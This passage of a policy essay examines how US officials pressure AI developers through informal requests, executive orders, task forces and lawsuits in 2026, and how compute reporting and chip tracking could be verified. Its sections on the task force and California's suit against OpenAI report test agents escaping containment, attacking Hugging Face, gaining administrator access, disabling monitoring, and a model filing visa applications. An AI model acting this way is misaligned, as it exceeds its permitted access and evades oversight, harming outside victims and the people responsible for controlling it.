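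In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) worries more about secrecy. He cites evidence that regulatory threats work in industries from breakfast cereals to hedge funds, and he doesn't assume that such threats are bad. He counts as a threat any statement or action by officials with power over a company that suggests they want it to change, even if they mention no consequences. This includes official studies and reports, which Wu left out.

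Outsiders see little of this pressure. Álvarez Ugarte looked at 92 events from 2021 that a judge described in a lawsuit over federal pressure on social media companies. They included 51 emails and 14 meetings, and only 23 were public, such as speeches and press conferences. Critics say the judge misrepresented some of the messages, but this matters less for a count of how people communicated. When an official criticises a company in public, the two sides have probably been talking in private for some time.

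Secrecy also lets officials obtain measures that legislators have rejected. After two anti-piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA, failed in Congress, major internet companies voluntarily adopted some of the same measures. This time there was no vote in which the bills' opponents could block them. Álvarez Ugarte wants officials and companies to keep records of these conversations and disclose them regularly. Officials could still give the quick warnings Wu discusses, but abuse would be easier to spot.

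### The June order and two model releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and the White House began drafting an executive order in response. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

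The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

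BGR expected some objections to the 30 days, but called a voluntary framework a workable starting point. Segerson and Miceli's model would predict mild terms like these. The White House had no law that could force developers to submit their models and did not want one, so it had to offer terms they would accept.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June and had taken it offline by Friday. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to the model, apparently after a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and concern that users could get round its safeguards. The restrictions applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States. According to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), Anthropic said it could not enforce them without shutting the model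 down for everyone. It also said officials had helped test the model and assured the company it was safe.

The letter was a direct order under export controls that nobody in the industry had expected the government to use this way. After private negotiations, Fable returned a few weeks later with tighter safeguards.

Shortly afterwards, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said publicly that it had limited the release at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer, and that the programme is voluntary "in name only".

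The request would have been very hard for OpenAI to refuse. OpenAI stood to lose less than two weeks of wider sales by complying, and a competitor had just lost its best model for longer than that. The government also didn't need to win a lawsuit first. OpenAI might have agreed even without this pressure, because it wanted good relations with the government or thought the request was sensible.

The liberal Center for American Progress and Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, rarely agree about regulation, but both call the new arrangement licensing in disguise. Londoño thinks it may be worse than open licensing, because a licensing agency would have to follow a law, give reasons and hear appeals. Under the new arrangement, nobody outside the talks knows what made the two models too dangerous to release, or what later made them safe enough.

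This is a serious problem for Wu's argument. The request to OpenAI had the advantages he described, since it took effect at once and ended within two weeks. The White House could have kept those advantages while publishing what it was asking for, why, and when the restriction would end. The public learned of the request because OpenAI chose to mention it.

The administration has been just as quiet about the framework itself. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and invited several large developers to a briefing, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they would not comment on whether they would publish it. Developers who were not invited would have to decide whether to join a programme without knowing its terms. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called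 for the framework's publication on behalf of a group of organisations, partly because Congress was considering its own legislation on frontier AI.

The risk of favouritism is another reason to publish. Under the order, the government helps choose the trusted partners that get early access to a model. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly pick their political allies, or let one company release a model while holding back its competitor's. It has no evidence that officials have done this, but outsiders would have trouble finding out.

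### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised to set up internal controls, teams to run them, outside audits and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

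The administration sent mixed signals about what would happen if companies broke these promises. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A company that believed him would have little reason to do anything expensive to keep its promises. But the White House was also considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

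The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the six companies to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) summarised the White House's statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| By 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
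| By 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| By 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates are useful because a journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. But they only cover hiring auditors, not publishing what the auditors find, and the standards are internal. None of this costs much for companies of this size. We would expect this from a weak threat, which can get companies to accept inexpensive commitments but not to delay a profitable product.

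### The Super Intelligence Force

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported the creation of a task force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon.

The leaders first warned AI companies after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications to the State Department. They said developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*), and that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the warning, which was the leaders'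 first action, as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers.

The leaders named no penalty, and the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. The warning did not prompt the visa disclosure, since Anthropic itself had already reported the episode to the government. The warning may affect a company still deciding whether to report something more embarrassing.

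The warning is harder to ignore because Ferguson also chairs the FTC, which can demand a company's files and sue it. A company that gets a request from the task force knows that he is one of the people behind it. The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic the day before that meeting, but the timing may be a coincidence, since its investigation had started months earlier.

As an example of the task force's approach, Clayton later said it had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a recurrence. He wanted the public to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", MeriTalk (2026) reported. Unlike most police work, however, the task force's instructions did not appear to rest on a specific law. Clayton also said the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

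Companies soon got a clearer idea of what officials wanted. On 16 October the NSA and two civilian agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers who train and test agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies recommended that developers assess risks before each test, give agents only the access they need, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a test's security. Unlike the standards behind the June requests, this advice is public, so anyone can dispute it.

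The Justice Department set up its own AI task force, announced on 5 November, to coordinate civil and criminal enforcement. This may make developers think a lawsuit is only slightly more likely, because National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a body mainly concerned with foreign spies, criminal gangs and fraud, and with supporting innovation.

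The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from its first meeting to make its recommendations, so they are due by mid-February 2027. The companies' last deadlines under the accord fall about two weeks earlier. A developer that wants to avoid mandatory reporting therefore has a good reason to meet those deadlines, at least until the task force decides what to recommend.

### Guidance without fines in Japan

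Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, relies on requests. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the act contains no fines.

Japanese ministries have steered companies through informal requests for decades, and a 1993 law limits how they do it. Officials must make clear what they want and who is responsible for the request. They must generally put it in writing if the company asks, and they may not punish a company for refusing. A company that needs the ministry's goodwill for something else may still think it unwise to refuse, but it can show others what the ministry wanted, whereas OpenAI's customers had no such document to read in June.

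The Japanese approach is weak against companies with little to lose in Japan, which can ignore the advice unless another law applies. The government could still name such a company in public or ask parliament for stronger powers.

### Persuasion and coercion

American courts allow officials to persuade people to stop publishing or supporting something, but not to coerce them into it. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone, but its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions to the attorney general, and police officers visited one distributor afterwards to ask what it had done. That distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, even though the distributor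 had been legally free to ignore the notices.

The Massachusetts railroad commissioners had also written letters and referred stubborn companies to the attorney general, but their requests were about train brakes. The same method raises a constitutional problem when officials use it against speech.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressuring insurers to stop doing business with it because of its support for gun rights. It claimed she had privately offered to go easy on one insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer cooperated. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the alleged conduct would violate the First Amendment. In such cases, judges can consider the officials' words and tone, their power over the company, whether the company understood their words as a threat, and whether they mentioned consequences.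 Officials may still criticise an organisation as forcefully as they like.

A few weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court dismissed a case about federal pressure on social media companies to remove posts. The plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the platforms to restrict their posts, since the platforms had their own policies and reasons to enforce them. Álvarez Ugarte points out that such a link is often hard to prove without years of private messages. Pressured companies also seldom sue. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress in 2024 that the government's pressure had been wrong and that he regretted not being more outspoken about it.

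These cases would give an AI developer little protection against most safety requests. A request to report a break-in or close a network connection has almost nothing to do with speech. But a developer would have a strong claim if officials asked it to change how a chatbot answers questions about the president and hinted at export controls. A request to delay a whole model is harder to classify because courts have not settled how far a model's output counts as its developer's speech. A developer could instead argue that officials had exceeded their legal powers, but then it might face the problem Brito described and have to wait until they did more than ask.

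Disagreeing with the government can be expensive, as Anthropic has found. Since February 2026 the Defense Department has been fighting in federal court to designate the company a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over a contract for AI on classified systems. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract the day after the government acted against Anthropic. The government may choose its suppliers, but it may not use an official power to punish a company for its views, so the reason for the designation matters. In the meantime, any developer deciding whether to refuse a request has to consider that it might lose government contracts, even if the request has nothing to do with them.

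## The lawsuit behind the pressure: how safety statements become legal claims

A request from officials carries more weight if they could win a lawsuit against a company that refused it. American law has few rules on how to test an AI model, but it has long barred companies from misleading people about what they do. In 2026 California and several other states sued OpenAI partly over its assurances about safety.

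### What makes a statement deceptive

The FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices without defining them. The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. The agency has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what people bought or did. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

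In 2020, the FTC accused the video-calling company Zoom of falsely promising end-to-end encryption, which would have stopped even Zoom from listening to its customers' calls. No law required Zoom to offer this encryption, but the company had said it did. Zoom settled and agreed to run a security programme and have outsiders assess it every two years.

Similarly, a developer may be free to connect a test to the internet but not to tell customers that it never does. Specific promises are easier to enforce. An investigator can check "we isolate every test from the internet" against network logs. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said in 2025 that safety was the company's highest priority, which gives an investigator little to check. Judges often dismiss such statements as puffery, or boasting too vague for anyone to rely on. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague, though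 laws that require a detailed safety framework make this harder.

The FTC usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives people. The agency can obtain an order, typically lasting 20 years, and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 privacy order.

### California's laws

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if no one was actually deceived. It is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law. Judges have used several tests for unfairness, and in one they weigh the harm a practice does against the company's reasons for it. The state can therefore challenge a badly run safety test as unfair even if no statute mentions it, though it is hard to predict whether a judge will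 agree.

The UCL also applies to statements outside advertisements. In the 1990s Nike answered critics of its overseas factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike, claiming it had lied about working conditions. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the First Amendment did not give these statements the full protection of political speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to people who might buy its shoes. The two sides settled before any court decided whether the claims were false. A developer's blog post about how it tests its models looks similar, since it also makes factual claims about the company's own business to potential customers.

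A public nuisance harms health, or interferes with the use of property, for a whole community or a considerable number of people. The harm has to be substantial and outweigh the social value of the conduct. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. They later agreed to pay $305 million. Other courts have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, saying nuisance law did not cover the sale of a legal product.

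SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its own safety framework. The law excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

This exception could protect a company whose framework is ambiguous. In its dispute with The Midas Project, OpenAI said its own framework was ambiguous. A judge might disagree with OpenAI's reading and still find it reasonable.

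| Law | Who can sue | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act (deception) | The FTC | Usually no penalty until a company breaks an order |
| UCL | The attorney general, local prosecutors, and private parties that lost money or property | Up to $2,500 per violation, for public prosecutors only |
| Public nuisance | Mainly public officials | The cost of ending the nuisance |
| SB 53 | The attorney general only | Up to $1 million per violation by a large developer |

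UCL penalties of up to $2,500 per violation can add up to more than SB 53's $1 million, depending on what a judge counts as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted more than 240,000 misleading communications as separate violations and set the penalty at $1,250 each.

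### The investigation of OpenAI

State officials pressured OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face attack in July. Alabama subpoenaed the company in August to find out whether it had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). A coalition of states also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests behind the attack until it could show that it would run them responsibly.

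California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he said the same month that his office was also examining Anthropic. On 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which his office made public in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said it would provide information about the attack and what it had done since.

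Bonta sued less than seven weeks later, on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

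Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena before suing over anything else. But a lawsuit can also produce information, because each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. If the case survives OpenAI's first objections, the company may have to hand over much of what it withheld.

### The statements California calls deceptive

The complaint contrasts OpenAI's assurances about its research with what happened in the summer. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, adds the allegation about OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

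| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state says happened |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| It tested models in environments strong enough to contain them | Agents reached the internet, and others gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems |
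| Its Preparedness Framework called for continuous monitoring | It never put that monitoring in place |

According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Although SB 53 covers this kind of statement, the complaint's title page cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also describes two claims, one under each law. A violation of SB 53 could still count as an "unlawful" practice under the UCL. The UCL's ban on fraudulent practices may be easier to use, since the state doesn't have to connect each statement to catastrophic risk or a framework,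 and OpenAI can't defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith.

### What the 80 incidents are

The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". According to NPR, this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

Bonta's office has also described the figure more dramatically. Its press release called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. But an agent could escape its test environment without attacking anyone, and International Business Times UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure shows that escapes were common, but it will be unclear how serious most of them were until the state or OpenAI publishes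 a list.

### What California wants

The state is asking for an injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance, restitution, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The two defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC. If the judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the maximum penalty would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If the judge counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled Californians, the maximum would be $5 billion. Judges have a lot of discretion over such penalties, so the final amount could be far from either figure.

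The injunction could matter more, because it would directly control OpenAI's conduct, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it disobeyed. Bonta wants the judge to make OpenAI develop and test its models safely, but an order has to be specific enough for a company to know what would break it. When he pressed OpenAI about ChatGPT in 2025, he said, "We leave it to them for the how" (quoted in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025)). But in court, his lawyers will have to propose particular measures, such as keeping certain tests off the internet or having a person review alerts within an hour, and defend them against OpenAI's engineers.

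OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. It also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

The first point is a weak defence to the deception claim, because a company that says it has solved a problem can mislead people even if its competitors have the same problem. It may help more against the nuisance claim. OpenAI could argue that nobody yet knows how to contain such agents perfectly, and that society benefits when developers discover dangerous behaviour in tests rather than after release. California answers that the harm outweighs the value of *unsafe* testing, so the case may depend on whether safer tests were available at a reasonable cost.

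### Who was misled, and who was harmed

California's case is harder because deception law protects people who rely on what a company says. A ChatGPT subscriber might have read that OpenAI tested its models in secure environments, but this may not have affected the decision to subscribe. Hugging Face was the victim of the attack, but agents would have broken into its systems whatever OpenAI had told its customers. The state can reply that businesses care whether a supplier controls its own software. It can also fall back on its unfairness and nuisance claims, which don't require anyone to have believed a promise.

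Four nonprofit groups used the UCL differently on 12 November, four days before Bonta. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. It relies heavily on the companies' warnings about AI, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that there is about a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". It also quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic said that a catastrophic incident might be too big for the whole insurance industry to cover.

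The plaintiffs can use these warnings as evidence that developers knew about the danger and carried on. A developer can therefore be sued over its reassurances in one case and have its warnings used against it in another. The safest thing to publish is an accurate account of what it has tested and what it still can't control, though a plaintiff can use even that.

### What the suit does to other developers' calculations

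Bonta sued OpenAI even though California had financial reasons to avoid a lawsuit. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Because he sued anyway, another developer that gets a subpoena from him, especially one planning to answer with blog posts, should now take the chance of a lawsuit more seriously.

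But the strength of a legal threat also depends on the state's chance of winning. If a judge dismisses the case, developers will know that these laws don't reach accidents during testing, and the next letter from an attorney general will worry them less. It will worry them more if the state wins, or even if it only gets past a motion to dismiss, since OpenAI would then have to open its files. No court has ruled on any of the allegations yet.

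### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Other states have sued OpenAI over the harm ChatGPT allegedly does to its users. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), its complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance. It names Sam Altman personally and asks for up to $10,000 per violation. Fortune (2026) reported later that month on an investigation by several states, and OpenAI promised to respond "constructively".

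In October a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI in courts across the country, Reuters reported. A count of nine probably includes Florida's earlier case. The eight states say ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The lawsuits also accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults with dangerous medical advice and of making its chatbot seem compassionate while it preyed on vulnerable people, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

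These cases fit consumer law better than California's does, because the people OpenAI allegedly misled are also the ones who were hurt. The states still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the harm and persuade judges to treat its friendly manner as a deceptive practice by the company. OpenAI may also argue that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output.

Even before any ruling, eight cases in different courts put more pressure on OpenAI than one case would. The company has to pay lawyers in each state, and a win in one court won't necessarily end the case in another, so it might reasonably settle claims it expected to defeat. A settlement could change ChatGPT for everyone, but other developers still wouldn't know what the law requires.

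### The restructuring bargain

California and Delaware got safety commitments from OpenAI in 2025 without suing it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it proposed to restructure its commercial arm so that the nonprofit would no longer control it. A charity has to use its assets for its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce this. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had authority over the plan because OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices and other nonprofits, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

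OpenAI still wanted to restructure and was in a hurry. SoftBank, the Japanese investor leading a $40 billion funding round, could reduce its investment if OpenAI had not changed its structure by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025). The attorneys general could therefore hurt the company without winning in court, just by continuing to ask questions until January.

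The attorneys general used this position to press OpenAI about safety. In September 2025, after reports linking ChatGPT to several deaths, they met OpenAI's lawyers and then sent the company a letter, quoted in Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025). They wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. A charity's purpose is legally binding, unlike an ordinary company's mission statement. OpenAI announced parental controls that same week, although a lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who had killed himself may have influenced that decision more than the attorneys general did.

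Bonta announced the result on 28 October in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). He said that a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations" had secured concessions on charitable assets and safety, and a commitment to stay in California. Under the terms Delaware published, the new company's directors must consider only its mission, not its shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can require precautions and block a model's release.

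The attorneys general's power to stop a release could cost OpenAI far more than the auditors it agreed to hire under the White House accord. They got that power because OpenAI needed something from them by a deadline. They could use that advantage only once, and the restructuring was already complete when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than nine months later. The power to stop releases did not prevent the attack because the agents were running on experimental models in a test. If Bonta wants OpenAI to test its models differently now, he needs a court order or a settlement.

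## Compute data: what to ask for and how to check it

California has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own files to find out how OpenAI ran its tests. Officials can check a developer's compute use more easily, because other companies make the chips, house many of them and supply the electricity. Several governments already use compute to decide which developers must report to them, and in 2024 the United States proposed requiring developers to report on their compute every quarter.

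### What officials can learn from compute

Officials can learn from a compute report who is training very large models, when and where. They can also get some warning. If a developer reports in April that it will start a big training run in August, the government has four months to arrange testers.

Officials can't tell from a compute report what a model can do or whether it is safe. Two developers could use the same amount of compute, and only one might train its model to refuse requests for help with hacking. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested using a high compute threshold to identify models that could be dangerous, but warned that better data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model. Compute is therefore a good way to decide which developers to question, but officials need test results to judge a model.

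### The calculation

Anyone who knows four things about a training run can estimate its compute:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

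Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation. Together the chips do 4 × 10^19 operations per second. A 90-day run lasts 7,776,000 seconds, so it uses about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. It passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 on the third day and the American state laws' threshold of 10^26 after about 29 days. A developer with only 33,000 of these chips could still reach 10^26 in 90 days.

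Outsiders can check the number of chips and the dates, but usually only the developer knows the utilisation. Not knowing it often doesn't matter. The same run would use 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50 per cent, both well over the threshold. But if the developer stopped after 29 days, the run would use only 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 30 per cent and fall outside the state laws. Officials should therefore ask for all four numbers as well as the total.

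They also need to say how to count operations. Many chips do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, so a peak speed is of little use unless the developer says which number format it used. The proposed American rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a developer that counted them as one would halve its total.

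A second way to estimate compute uses the model instead of the chips. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside a model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also reported about 2.7 million hours of chip time. At a 16-bit peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second, the chips could have done 9.6 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the figures imply a utilisation of about a third, which is believable. A utilisation of 95 per cent would probably have meant that at least one of the figures was wrong.

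### Checking with suppliers

Comparing these two estimates can reveal careless errors in a report, but a dishonest developer could make its figures agree. To detect that, officials need records kept by someone other than the developer.

Suppose a developer reports training a model on 25,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. The chip maker's records show 100,000 chips delivered to the same site. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 25,000 of them would draw 35 megawatts, but the utility's meter shows a steady 140 megawatts. The developer may have lied about the training run, or it may have been using the other 75,000 chips to answer customers' questions. Officials can't tell which from the meter, but the discrepancy gives them a reason to ask for logs of what each group of chips was doing.

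| Source | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | How many chips a company bought | Resale, smuggling and what the chips are doing |
| Cloud records | How many chips a developer rented, and for how long | Chips the developer owns |
| Grid connections | How much power a site can draw and does draw | Power generated on site |
| Satellite images | Where a data centre is, how big it is and when it was built | Which chips are inside and whether they are running |

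Chip sales are a good place to start because a few companies make most of the chips. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much electricity American data centres consume, using equipment shipments and models of how much power each device and its cooling need. It forecasts that data centres will use between 9.5 and 15.3 per cent of the country's electricity in 2030. The range is wide because nobody knows how many devices companies will buy. Officials checking one developer could count the chips it has already received.

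Cloud records are the closest to the data needed for the calculation, since a bill for rented chips shows how many were rented and for how long. But cloud companies are not always independent of the developers they supply. The FTC found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in such developers. Google also trains its own models on its own chips.

A developer that wants a lot of power usually has to ask a utility for it well in advance. CSMaP's *The Hidden Regulators*, a New York University study, explains that the state commissions that regulate utilities can influence data centres through rulemaking, prices, permits, planning and advice. Their hearings are often public, but outsiders have trouble finding them. There may soon be a federal source as well. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), federal energy regulators have approved a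 register of large loads, to which utilities would report customers that use 50 megawatts or more. With the chips in the example, a 50-megawatt site could pass 10^26 FLOP in about 80 days. The register should therefore list most single sites that could reach that total within a few months, though a developer could spread a training run over several smaller sites.

Satellite images can show whether a list of sites is complete. A Harvard-led study started with 675 possible sites from a commercial database and confirmed 403 large data centres using satellite images and maps of building outlines, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. The researchers estimated that the sites used 82 terawatt-hours of electricity a year in total, by multiplying each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and by an assumed level of use.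 The average site had a capacity of 39.9 megawatts, so they must have assumed that the sites ran at somewhat less than 60 per cent of capacity. The estimate is too low if the sites actually ran at a higher level.

The researchers' estimate for Virginia came to about 15 per cent of the state's electricity sales. According to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*, Dominion Energy, the largest seller there, says data centres bought 28 per cent of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the study left out smaller data centres and Dominion doesn't serve the whole state. But a regulator with access to Dominion's meter readings doesn't need to estimate those sales from photographs.

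### Finding out where chips go

A sales record shows who first bought a chip but not where it is now. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) includes one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. That is more than four times the number in the 100,000-chip example.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check the location of advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company declarations and location signals as possible methods. In the signal method, a computer at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at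 most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. But Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits. The industry's claim that tracking may be infeasible now seems hard to defend.

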